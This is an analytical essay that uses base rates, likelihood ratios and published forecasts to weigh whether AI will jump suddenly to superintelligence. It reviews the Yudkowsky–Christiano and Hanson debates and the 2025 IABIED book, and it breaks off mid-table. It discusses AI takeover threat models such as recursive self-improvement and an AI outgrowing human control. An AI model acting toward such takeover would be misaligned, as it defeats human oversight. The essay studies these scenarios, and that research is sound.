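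Shah instead lowered the estimate, from 24% to 5% or less, which implies a ratio of one sixth at most. Much of that drop came from narrowing the question to a jump as AI reaches human level, not from evidence about AI. The narrowing alone lowered the 24% to about 9%, and going from 9% to 5% takes a ratio of only about a half.

In his debate with Yudkowsky's defenders, Shah took about 5% as his starting point for AI. Earlier in the discussion, one defender had said he could understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's picture of the future 25% and thought Yudkowsky's own confidence, which the defender guessed was 90%, was absurdly high. The table shows what each of these positions requires. The last row starts from 1%, roughly what remains of the 24% if only a jump in the five years around human level counts.

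| Starting probability | Probability for AI | Implied ratio | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 5% | 1/6 | Shah, including his change of question |
| 10% | 30% | 3.9 | Sempere |
| 5% | 25% | about 6 | Somebody who takes Yudkowsky's view seriously |
| 5% | 90% | about 170 | Somebody confident that Yudkowsky is right |
| 1% | 90% | about 890 | The same person with a narrower starting point |

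High confidence requires strong evidence. Raising a probability from 5% to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of about 6, and raising it from 25% to 90% takes a further ratio of 27.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the situation to crossing a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau with three cliffs along the way. A traveller would need a good deal of evidence to believe that a cliff bigger than any of them lies in the next mile. At three cliffs per thousand miles, the next mile has a 0.3% chance of containing one. Even for a cliff of ordinary size, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330 would raise that chance only to 50%.

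### Published probabilities

Published probabilities of a jump or a fast takeoff range from about 1% to 60%, mostly because people are forecasting different things.

The newest figures come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how AI might automate AI research. It forecasts the time from an automated coder, which could replace a developer's whole coding staff, to superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, multiplying the odds by about 1.2 and 2. His main reasons were that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that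 researchers with plenty of AI labour could switch to work that needs less computing power.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's own probabilities for how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. He warned that these probabilities were still changing and not robust.

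Robin Hanson is the most sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) reports that he thought a takeoff within days or weeks "very unlikely", mainly because he believes the brain consists of many different modules. If a task takes equal time in each of 20 modules, making one of them instantaneous saves only 5% of the time. He also suggested using ordinary software as the benchmark, since a software advance usually gives its developer a large advantage in one industry and a small one in the world economy.

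Hanson's number is for a narrower event he calls "foom". Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* describes it as a single system that starts small, with a small team behind it, and quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He reportedly put the chance of such a system taking over the world at about 1%, and thought this high enough to justify precautions. The 1% does not cover AI built by large companies or governments.

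| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland), 2025 | Superintelligence within one year of an automated coder | 30% |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland), 2025 | Superintelligence within three years of an automated coder | 60% |
| METR's pilot study, 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| A commentator on Byrnes's essay, 2025 | One advance worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI fully automates AI research | 10% |
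| The same commentator, 2025 | A small team with few chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks | 3% |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year | 25% |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under three years | 50% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2022 | World output doubles in one year without first completing a four-year doubling | 31% |
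| Christiano, 2021 | World output doubles in one year without first completing a four-year doubling | about 30% |
| Christiano, 2021 | The more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes | 10% to 20% |
| Sempere, 2020 | AI has a large robust jump at some point | 30% |
| Hanson, undated | A small team's AI outgrows the world economy and takes over | 1% |

Only Sempere reached his figure by adjusting a count of past jumps, so the other figures should be compared with the historical frequency cautiously. The nearest base rate for Christiano's output test is roughly 10%, for sharp changes in growth. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by 3.9, the same factor as Sempere's.

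Definitions can matter as much as evidence. When Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI can do 20% of AI research tasks, instead of 20% of all cognitive tasks, his probability of a takeoff in under a year falls from 25% to 10%. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of one third to lower it that much. The probability falls because he expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so the acceleration would already be well under way by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

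Actual changes of mind have been small. Metaculus forecasters gave 69% to a slow takeoff, down about 4 points from before Yudkowsky and Christiano debated. The debate therefore raised their probability of a fast takeoff from about 27% to 31%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.2. The commentator on Byrnes's essay is one of the few people to state a ratio. He thought the recent surge of investment in AI favoured gradual progress by about two to one, since Yudkowsky had not expected large economic effects before the end. That ratio lowers a 30% belief in a sudden takeoff to 18%, but a 90% belief only to 82%.

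### How often an equally good argument fails

However good an argument for a jump is, the share of jumping technologies that had an equally good one can't exceed 100%. Its likelihood ratio therefore has an upper limit:

largest possible ratio = 1 ÷ share of non-jumping technologies with an equally good argument.

A false alarm is a technology that had such an argument but did not jump. With Sempere's ratio of 3.9, as many as one in four non-jumping technologies could be false alarms. With a ratio of 170, fewer than one in 170 could be, and with a ratio of 890, fewer than one in 890.

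Shah gave the example of a randomly generated claim that a hypothetical woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about her should give the claim a probability below 10%. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise it a little, learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot, and seeing the skeleton should raise it to nearly 100%. Evidence should raise the probability more if it rarely appears when the claim is false. Many people love Halloween without owning a fake skeleton, but few would see a skeleton that wasn't there. Shah thought nobody had yet found a detail about AI that should move him far from 5%.

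Another sceptic in the debate would look for false alarms among start-ups. He didn't see how he could give more than a 5% chance to a sudden AI takeover of the kind Yudkowsky describes without giving the same to countless start-ups that expect to revolutionise their industries. Their stories, he said, also sound plausible on their own terms and also depend on facts about the physical world that he doesn't know. He pointed to a very successful investor who had backed many companies with grand plans for physical products. As far as he knew, none had come close to carrying out those plans, though some had made money on something far less exciting.

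A forecaster who gives 5% to each of 200 such claims should expect about ten to come true. If none do, the arguments for them were much weaker than they seemed, and an equally persuasive argument about AI should get a smaller ratio.

Feedback loops are another source of false alarms. Hanson noted that economic models sometimes contain loops that could explode in theory but rarely do in practice.

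Nobody has counted how many technologies that did not jump once had an argument as good as the one for AI. Suppose a historian checked 38 technologies that did not jump, as many as there are trends in AI Impacts' collection, and found that none had such an argument. Even that result would not support a ratio of 170. If the true rate of these false alarms were f, the chance of finding none would be (1 − f)³⁸. That chance is 5% when f is 7.6%, so the result would still be compatible with a rate of about 8%. It would support a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.076, or about 13, which would raise a 5% prior to 41%.

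The ratio of 13 is generous. Only 26 of AI Impacts' 38 trends lacked a large robust jump, and 26 clean cases support a ratio of just 9. One false alarm among the 38 would also lower the ratio, to about 8. A less cautious forecaster could use Laplace's rule, which estimates the false-alarm rate after 38 clean cases at 1 in 40. A ratio of 40 would raise a 5% prior to 68%, still well short of 90%.

| Ratio to support | Non-jumping technologies needed, all without a false alarm |
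|---|---|
| 4 | 11 |
| 13 | 38 |
| 170 | about 510 |
| 890 | about 2,670 |

Historians will never have 2,670 well-documented technologies for which they can reconstruct what people could have argued beforehand. The true rate of false alarms could still be one in a thousand, so the calculation doesn't show that a ratio of 890 is wrong. But anyone who uses a ratio that large has to defend it on other grounds.

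The same test applies in reverse to arguments against a jump. A ratio of one sixth requires that at most one in six technologies that jumped had an equally good argument for smooth progress. At least three of the ten large robust jumps (the superconductor, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun) had no cause that outsiders could easily have identified in advance, so the lack of a visible cause can't justify a ratio much below 0.3. After narrowing the question, Shah needs a ratio of about a half, which passes the test.

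### Arguments that share a premise

If no single argument has a ratio of 170, a forecaster could combine several weaker ones, but this works only if the arguments fail independently. Suppose two arguments each apply to 80 of 100 technologies that jumped and 20 of 100 that didn't. Each has a ratio of 4, but the ratio for both together depends on how often they apply to the same technologies.

| Evidence | Jumping technologies (100) | Non-jumping technologies (100) | Ratio |
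|---|---|---|---|
| Either argument alone | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Both, if they are independent | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Both, if they usually occur together | 72 | 15 | 4.8 |

In the last row, three quarters of the non-jumping technologies to which one argument applies also fit the other, so the second argument adds a factor of only 1.2.

The error from treating overlapping arguments as independent grows with each argument added. Four independent arguments, each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 256, which raises a 5% prior to 93%. If each argument after the first multiplies the combined ratio by only 1.2, that ratio is 6.9 and the probability is 27%. Two people could agree on the strength of each argument taken singly and still reach probabilities as far apart as the 25% and 90% rows in the first table, because one of them treats the arguments as independent.

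Several common arguments for an AI jump overlap in this way. People infer a simple core to intelligence from the small size of the human genome, from the uniform structure of the cortex, and from the short evolutionary time between apes and humans. If intelligence turned out to need thousands of separate mechanisms, as Hanson suspects, all three arguments would lose most of their force. A forecaster can check for overlap by imagining that one argument has failed and asking whether another still seems as convincing.

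Sceptics can make the same mistake. *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) lists three things that a foom scenario would need: a very uneven technological advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. Hanson argues that each is rare, so a technology with all three must be rarer still. A reader replied that the first two seem closely related, because an AI able to improve itself would produce fast and perhaps uneven progress.

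Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If a technology that improves abilities across the board has a 50% chance of also advancing unevenly, that rises fivefold to 0.5%. Secrecy might also be linked to the others, since a developer with a large and general lead would have more reason to hide it.

Forecasters can also agree because they share a source. Christiano, the Metaculus forecasters and Lifland all give about 30% for some version of a fast takeoff. The Metaculus question uses Christiano's own definition, and its forecasters changed their estimates after reading his debate with Yudkowsky, so their agreement with him is weak confirmation. Lifland was forecasting a different event, so his 30% doesn't confirm theirs.

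### When the mechanism is known

People who think a jump is very likely can reply that we don't need to count past false alarms when we know how something works. Nuclear fission is the best example. By 1940 physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and that the split releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction between atoms. They also knew that it frees more neutrons, which can split other nuclei.

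Whether this produces an explosion depends on how many of the freed neutrons, on average, cause another split. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a tiny change in this number makes a large difference. Over 10,000 rounds, the reaction becomes about 22,000 times stronger if the number is 1.001 and about 22,000 times weaker if it is 0.999. A physicist who understood this in 1940 could reasonably have gone from 1% to 90% on the claim that a bomb with enough of the right uranium would far exceed every earlier explosive. That change multiplies the odds by about 890, and the physicist could have defended it without the histories of 2,670 other technologies.

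The limit on ratios still applied to the physicist, but here the relevant cases were the predictions of nuclear physics, which experimenters could test one after another in the laboratory. By the same calculation as before, about 500 tests without a serious failure would support a ratio of 170. A detailed mechanism can therefore justify a large ratio if it belongs to a theory that has already passed many tests. Manhattan Project scientists trusted their theory enough to use one of their two bomb designs without a full test explosion.

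The steam engine is an example of how much weaker the case is without such a theory. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not work out the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines until 1824. In between, engineers improved steam engines largely by trial and error. A persuasive story in 1698 about what steam would do had no tested theory behind it, so the right way to decide how much to trust it was to look at how often other persuasive stories had proved true.

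AI research is closer to the steam engineers' position. Self-improvement is the mechanism most like a chain reaction, but whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on a number, r, and Davidson and Houlden's range for r allows either outcome. Physicists could measure the neutrons released by fission directly, whereas the estimate of r rests largely on judgement.

The analogy is also open to question. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* finds no equivalent in AI of the neutrons that escape from a lump of uranium, and argues that any AI that can keep improving itself is in some sense above the threshold. On that account, a weak version of the self-improvement loop began when programmers first used AI to write code faster. Yudkowsky would answer that the weak version might last only a month before a strong one arrives.

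The AI Futures Project's model is the most detailed attempt to describe such a mechanism, but its forecasters claim far less certainty for it than physics provides. They based some of its parameters on data and guessed the rest. Between April and December 2025, the group moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model, considers it the best available but trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on dates.

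Byrnes makes specific predictions about a brain-like algorithm, but they are untested because nobody has built it. A working version that learned new skills as quickly as he expects, on as little hardware, would be strong evidence for them. The equivalent evidence for the self-improvement loop would be a direct measurement of r during automated research, precise enough to exclude 1. A result well above 1 could justify a large ratio in favour of accelerating progress, but it would raise the probability of a single large jump much less.

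## Why proponents of a fast takeoff set the historical rate aside

Every estimate so far started from a count of past jumps and then revised it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and several people who share his view think this is the wrong place to start. They would instead work out what general intelligence is and predict from that, and they think a count of bridges, ships and telegraphs adds almost nothing. Many of their opponents also think AI is dangerous, but doubt that anybody understands intelligence well enough to ignore the count.

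### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The argument goes back to a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's precedents were the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, during which people improved many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention helped with the next. Industrialisation did not happen at any single moment. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it far more capable than people within a few hours to a few years.

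Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be human brains copied into computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which counts against that part of his forecast but doesn't show that he was wrong about the pace.

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky explained his distrust of trends through a disagreement with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling at the usual pace even after superintelligent machines existed. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the chip designers thought a million times as fast as people. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If thinking were the only thing that took time, a doubling that used to take a year and a half would take 47 seconds. Building and testing chips would slow this down a great deal, but there would be no reason to expect the old pace. A trend depends on its inputs, so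 a forecaster who expects one of them to grow a millionfold can't simply extend the trend.

This is a good argument about the period after such minds exist, but it doesn't show how suddenly they would arrive. That was the point Hanson disputed, and Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side, has disputed it since.

### A superbomb foretold in 1800

In September 2021 Yudkowsky, Christiano and several others discussed the question again on a chat server. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a thought experiment. An alien visits in 1800 and announces that totally new physics will one day let people build a bomb that can destroy a city. How likely is it that the first such bomb will also destroy the Earth, perhaps by igniting the atmosphere?

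Bensinger argued that the answer depends on how the bomb works, and that centuries of gradual growth in boats and buildings are negligible evidence about the yield of a device that exploits unknown physics. A law that the first version of anything has little impact would need a physical mechanism, and he couldn't see what it would be, because nothing in physics corresponds to "impact". He didn't think the forecaster of 1800 should have expected the end of the world, but he thought a confident "no" would have been unjustified, even though it would have turned out right.

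Rohin Shah was willing to defend 5% as the answer in 1800, if one technology in twenty had shown an effect of that kind. He thought the forecaster should then move away from 5% on learning details, and that "totally new physics" is an important detail. Shah agreed that it makes the historical record harder to use, though he wouldn't discard the record even then. But he also thought the story contained extra information. If the alien says that the bomb works like the Sun, a listener can guess that it works unlike any known fire. Saying that AGI will work like the human brain similarly suggests that it will differ in kind from existing neural networks, and Shah doubted that it would.

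Readers of the exchange disagreed about whether anyone in 1800 could have improved on the 5% estimate. One thought so, because meteors strike the Earth, volcanoes erupt, and the ground contains many materials in many concentrations, yet none of this sets off a runaway reaction. A bomb that did something new would therefore need ingredients that rarely occur together in nature, which suggested to this reader that it would be expensive and have a limited effect. Another replied that a universe in which every nuclear weapon ignites its surroundings would have looked the same in 1800.

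A model can mislead by leaving out something nobody knows about. Before anyone knew about nuclear energy, physicists supposed that the Sun got its energy by slowly collapsing under its own gravity. This gave the Sun a maximum age lower than the minimum age geologists inferred from rocks. The geologists were right. The physicists' model lacked the Sun's main energy source, nuclear fusion. A model of intelligence could also be missing something, and the missing factor could either cause a jump or prevent one.

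### The wrong shop

Bensinger also compared using a technology-wide base rate to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Once you know what kind of shop it is, the rate for shops in general is irrelevant. General intelligence, he argued, has already transformed the world once, when humans acquired it, so knowing that the first telescope didn't take over the world doesn't help anyone predict the effects of a new general intelligence.

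This reasoning is correct if the shopper knows what kind of shop it is. If 1% of all shops stock a certain novel but 20% of bookshops do, a shopper who knows the shop is a bookshop should put the chance at 20% and ignore the 1%. But if the shopper has only seen some books in the window, and thinks the shop is equally likely to be a stationer's that never stocks novels, the chance is 10%.

The shopper also needs to know the rate within the narrower category. For general intelligence, the only case is humans. Laplace's rule turns one success in one trial into (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 67%, but most of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption. The figure also depends on what else belongs in the category. Yudkowsky thought natural selection, humans and AGI form an obvious set, but one too small and varied for proper statistics. Christiano asked why *Homo erectus*, chimpanzees and present-day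 AI don't belong in it too. If those three are added as cases that did not transform the world, Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33%.

AI could also transform the world without a sudden jump. Christiano expects it to do so and expects to see it coming. Bensinger's argument is a good reason not to dismiss AI as just another product, but the example of humans makes a sudden transformation more likely only if humans arose suddenly.

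### Why unrelated fields might be informative

Shah replied to both of Bensinger's examples that a regularity can hold across fields for a reason nobody has identified. Suppose that in a great many fields people very rarely discover something with an immediate large impact. We could conclude that this has a separate explanation in each field and that nothing carries over to AI, or that some common cause makes such discoveries rare and should be expected to operate in AI until somebody shows otherwise. Shah took the second view. Bensinger accepted that the argument is valid but doubted that it is strong enough to make an AGI out of nowhere seem absurd.

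A calculation partly supports Shah. If 20 unrelated fields each had an even chance of producing a jump, the probability of at most one jump among them would be 21 in 1,048,576, or about one in 50,000. So if jumps are rare in 20 unrelated fields, something probably keeps them rare, but it may not apply to AI.

Christiano proposed the crowded-field argument as the common cause, together with the observation that making something useful usually takes a lot of work. Yudkowsky agreed about the work but said the gradualist case also requires that several parties spend $10 billion before anybody spends $100 billion, and that the $10 billion buys a large benefit by itself. He thought that core research groups often don't gain much from growing past about 50 people, and that there is not always an earlier system that could do much of what the successful one does.

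Shah's example of Alice, who may have a fake skeleton at home, illustrates the general case for starting from a reference class. He could not justify his low probability with any fact about Alice, only by pointing to all the other people he has met who don't have one. An objector could complain that he should study Alice instead of Bob and Carol, but he would still be right to bet at ten to one against the skeleton with anyone who knows no more about her than he does. He thinks the same is true of AI until somebody produces a detail that matters in the way the haunted house does in Alice's case.

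Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was broadly sympathetic to giving claims about cognition more weight than historical examples, but he thought Bensinger gave history too little weight. He named three things people can learn from it: similarities between domains, how people make progress, and how forecasters go wrong. He found Bensinger's doubts about the first fairly compelling. On the second, he argued that if great leaps of insight are rare, a path to AGI that doesn't require them is more likely than one that does. On the third, he argued that if people usually exaggerate the difference between an old technology and a new one, they may be doing so with AI.

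Bensinger answered that neither of the last two lessons would have helped much in 1800. A bomb's explosive power depends on how it works, whichever path leads to it, and a forecaster who tries to correct for one bias will soon think of another in the opposite direction. He would rather spend the time on even a little uncertain physics. This seems right for a bomb's yield but is less convincing for AI, where the dispute is largely about how people will develop it. Grace's findings that progress on penicillin and the cotton gin was smoother than its reputation also suggest that the bias Ngo had in mind is real.

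Bensinger said it would make sense to him to call a surprise AGI absurd if Christiano understood human thought and GPT-3 in enough detail to show that the path from one to the other was already known. He couldn't see how the efficiency of markets or the record of other inventions could justify that conclusion. So a confident gradualist may be relying on a model of intelligence as much as Yudkowsky is.

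### What human evolution is evidence of

Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that some small changes to a mind bring a very wide range of abilities all at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change. The human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large. The earlier step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with little effect on the rest of the planet. Language, mathematics and spacecraft came after the next quadrupling, although natural selection added only a modest number of genes and favoured skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he remarks that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact.

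Astral Codex Ten estimates how long the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI might take. If brains began evolving about 500 million years ago and our lineage split from the chimpanzees' about 7 million years ago, the step from chimpanzee to human took 1.4% of the total time. The same share of the 70 years of AI research is one year, which would be too short for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects. The article itself calls the comparison forced, and the two histories need not have the same proportions.

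Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability. Designing tools or accumulating knowledge brought a chimpanzee little benefit in its way of life, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused for a long time. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are looking for every improvement that makes their systems more useful, so they shouldn't leave one that large unused. Grace's count supports this argument, since measures that were not the main point of a product jumped far more often than the rest.

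Jaan Tallinn, an investor who took part in the discussion, summarised another gradualist reading, in which human brains merely reached the point where culture could accumulate, and the accumulated culture made the spaceships possible. AI systems learn from that culture from the start, so they may have no equivalent threshold to cross.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's answer an argument from ignorance, because Christiano explains why AI's path might differ from evolution's and then assumes that the different path is smooth. The existence of humans shows that minds like ours are possible, regardless of how evolution produced them.

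Christiano also put a limit on how strongly the human case can support a jump in AI. Let p be the probability, if AI progress is going to be gradual, that human intelligence would have surged anyway because evolution was selecting for something else. The likelihood ratio of the human case is then at most 1 ÷ p, even if a surge were certain in a world where AI is going to jump.

| p | Largest possible ratio | Highest probability of a jump, starting from 5% |
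|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 34% |
| 1% | 100 | 84% |

Yudkowsky replied that theories that conveniently explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior. The disagreement is then entirely about that prior, p. A value of 1% looks too low, because biologists knew that evolution selects for reproduction long before anyone used that fact to defend gradualism. If p is between 10% and 50%, human evolution is evidence for a jump, but not enough to raise a forecaster's probability of one from 5% to 90%.

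The size of p also depends on what changed between chimpanzees and humans. In another transcript from September 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky discuss whether the change was mainly an increase in brain size. Cotra, who had used comparisons with the brain to forecast AI, asked Yudkowsky what he would conclude if it was. He said intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same and got predictably more in return, but he didn't believe it had. An elephant's brain weighs three or four times as much as a human's, and a big brain would have been a small added burden for a large dinosaur. He argued that if size alone brought such large gains, evolution should have favored much bigger brains long before, so better algorithms must have come first and made the extra size worthwhile.

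Christiano and Cotra replied that elephants need much of their brain to run a large body and seem to have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra added that dinosaurs may have had little use for general intelligence. Christiano pointed out that brain size has been growing at an accelerating rate among both primates and birds. Whatever made bigger brains advantageous must then have begun well before humans split from chimpanzees, and the rapid growth of human brains would be the end of a long acceleration. Yudkowsky thought the same pattern would be expected if algorithms mattered most. Cotra asked whether anybody had calculated how quickly human-sized brains should have evolved under either theory, and Yudkowsky had no calculation.

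### Criticality and the time an AI needs

Yudkowsky's other argument for a cliff is the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. For AI, the number that matters, k, is how much further improvement each improvement brings about. If k is below 1, one unit of outside help produces a limited total:

total improvement = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10 and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above it has no limit. A developer could therefore see the threshold coming, because the same amount of help would produce more and more as k approached 1. How much warning this gives depends on how fast k rises. The developer would have plenty of time to notice if k went from 0.5 to 1 over five years, but almost none if it did so in an afternoon. Yudkowsky grants that something just below the threshold always comes first. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was an almost critical pile of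 uranium an hour before it reached criticality.

Christiano instead asks how long any given AI system would take to reach superintelligence if people left it to improve itself. He expects this time to fall smoothly, and guessed that it halves each year. He thought that even GPT-3, after five person-years of engineering to prepare it, might eventually get there, though a billion copies might need billions of years on computers that never broke down. Ngo found this claim wild. Cotra suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the time is infinite for weak enough systems but disagreed about how it falls as systems improve. Christiano thinks it first becomes finite at a very large number and then comes down, while Yudkowsky thinks it drops almost immediately to a small number.

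Christiano's version allows a calculation that the chain reaction doesn't. Suppose a system started today would take four years, and the time needed halves every year.

| System started in year | Time it needs | Finishes in year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 |
| 1 | 2 years | 3 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 |

Starting too early means using a slow system, but waiting too long for a faster one wastes time. The first system to finish needs 1.44 times as long as the halving takes (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If the time needed halves every year, a takeoff would therefore last about 17 months. For a takeoff to last two hours, the time needed would have to halve every 83 minutes, which is the sudden drop that Christiano finds so surprising. The calculation leaves out the help that people would be giving the AI all along, and it treats the halving time as fixed.

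Yudkowsky was willing to consider takeoffs lasting anywhere from two hours to two years. Even the most extreme fast takeoff that Christiano found plausible was slower than two hours. In Christiano's scenario, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over its own development, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after that point fit into twelve months. Christiano thought this scenario rather unlikely.

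### Redrawing the reference class

Each side suspects the other of choosing comparisons to suit its conclusion. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis" and parodies it by arguing that AI will be slow because it has a hard case like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. Yudkowsky often cites nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins). Christiano prefers computers, ships, chess programs and world output. By 2013 Yudkowsky had concluded that the available analogies contradict one another and that forecasters should study the mechanism instead. Astral Codex Ten fairly objects that he should then have stopped using chimpanzees as an analogy.

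Christiano denied cherry-picking his cases. He said that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and he asked for any besides nuclear weapons in which a technology had the sort of impact Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky answered that a determined gradualist could make even the atomic bomb look like gradual progress by plotting destruction against the whole weapons industry's spending. The lists don't settle the dispute, but AI Impacts' collection comes closer to meeting both complaints than either man's list, because the group searched for jumps and measured each one against earlier data.

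Yudkowsky used people as an example to argue that gradualists are inconsistent. There are billions of humans, all built to nearly the same design, and Apple could offer almost any sum for someone 90% as good as its founder, Steve Jobs. A gradualist should have expected plenty of candidates close behind Jobs, but by Yudkowsky's account Jobs looked for one and failed. If gradualists say that their principle doesn't apply to people, Yudkowsky wants to know how they decide where it applies. He compared them to someone who claims that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, and who identifies those occasions partly by checking how the coin landed.

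Christiano saw no mystery in the rarity of people like Jobs. He expects future technologies to behave like past technologies and future elections like past elections, and people have always varied a great deal. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the conversation, explained that the job calls for several unusual qualities at once. If four independent qualities are each found in one person in a hundred, only one person in 100 million has them all, or about 80 in the whole world. Small differences between leaders are also worth more at a large company. Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had searched hard for a successor, and Yudkowsky's source was something a friend had told him.

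Shulman thought the same kind of data, on wealth, market shares and lead times, could be used for AI. Based on that data, he expects the developers of the best technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. That is more uneven than Hanson predicts but much less uneven than a takeoff by a single project.

A forecaster can reduce the temptation to redraw the reference class by naming several classes in advance and dividing the weight among them. Suppose 90% goes to ordinary technologies, with their 8% chance of a large robust jump, and 10% to general intelligences, with the 67% that Laplace's rule gives for one success in one trial. The weighted average is 7.2% + 6.7%, or about 14%. Almost half of that comes from a class with one member, whose jump nobody has measured in years of progress. If that class also includes chimpanzees, *Homo erectus* and present-day AI, the average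 falls to 10.5%.

### The case since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated their views in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of its online supplement called *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably." They concede that AI progress looks incremental by some measures, including METR's time horizons, but argue that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, as in nuclear fission and human evolution, and that feedback loops often create thresholds. They also say that nobody knows which change took humans over their threshold, so we can't tell how near AI is to one. The change may have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough. AI might need to be three or four times larger, or it might need a different design and a decade of research.

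Their figures allow a rough check on the first possibility. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion, so model size quadrupled about five times in four years. Each quadrupling was proportionally as large as the increase from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, yet none produced a comparable leap in ability. Parameters are not equivalent to neurons, and a sixth quadrupling could still produce such a leap, but the first five make it less likely that greater size alone is enough.

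In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their main argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. They think AI will eventually surpass people and that this will be fatal whether it happens quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one leaves less time to respond. They write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way.

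Clara Collier rejected this separation in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review. She noted that the book mentions a fast takeoff in two sentences of its introduction and never defends the idea, although recent AI progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent much longer there. In her view, the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence depends on a radical break. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, researchers can practise on systems only a little weaker than the dangerous one.

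A rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, points out that the book's own catastrophe story deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much until people have lost control. It compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where experience with spacecraft helps but there is only one attempt because a miss is irreversible. It adds that continuous progress need not be slow, since the scenario *AI 2027* reaches an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends. In the comments, Collier explained that she had deliberately not spent much time defending gradualism. She objected to the claim that current techniques will certainly fail, and would have agreed that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

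The rebuttal is right that a slow takeoff could still be disastrous, but an argument that holds at any speed gives no reason to raise the probability of a jump. In 2025 the case for a jump still rested on fission, feedback loops and chimpanzees, as it had in 2021, and its proponents claimed less for it. A review published in Lawfare that December counted what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that the book doesn't, and perhaps can't, settle.

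### How much weight history should get

Most of this disagreement comes down to one number. Let w be the weight a forecaster gives to the historical rate, leaving 1 − w for a model of intelligence:

probability = w × historical rate + (1 − w) × model's probability

If the historical rate is Shah's 5% and the model's probability is 90%, which is what Bensinger guessed Yudkowsky would give, then a weight of 0.1 on history gives 0.5% + 81%, or 81.5%. A weight of 0.9 gives 4.5% + 9%, or 13.5%. The word "Probably" in the 2025 supplement suggests less confidence than 90%, so the table also includes results with 60% for the model.

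| Weight on history | Model gives 90% | Model gives 60% | Model gives 90%, averaging the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 54.5% | 84% |
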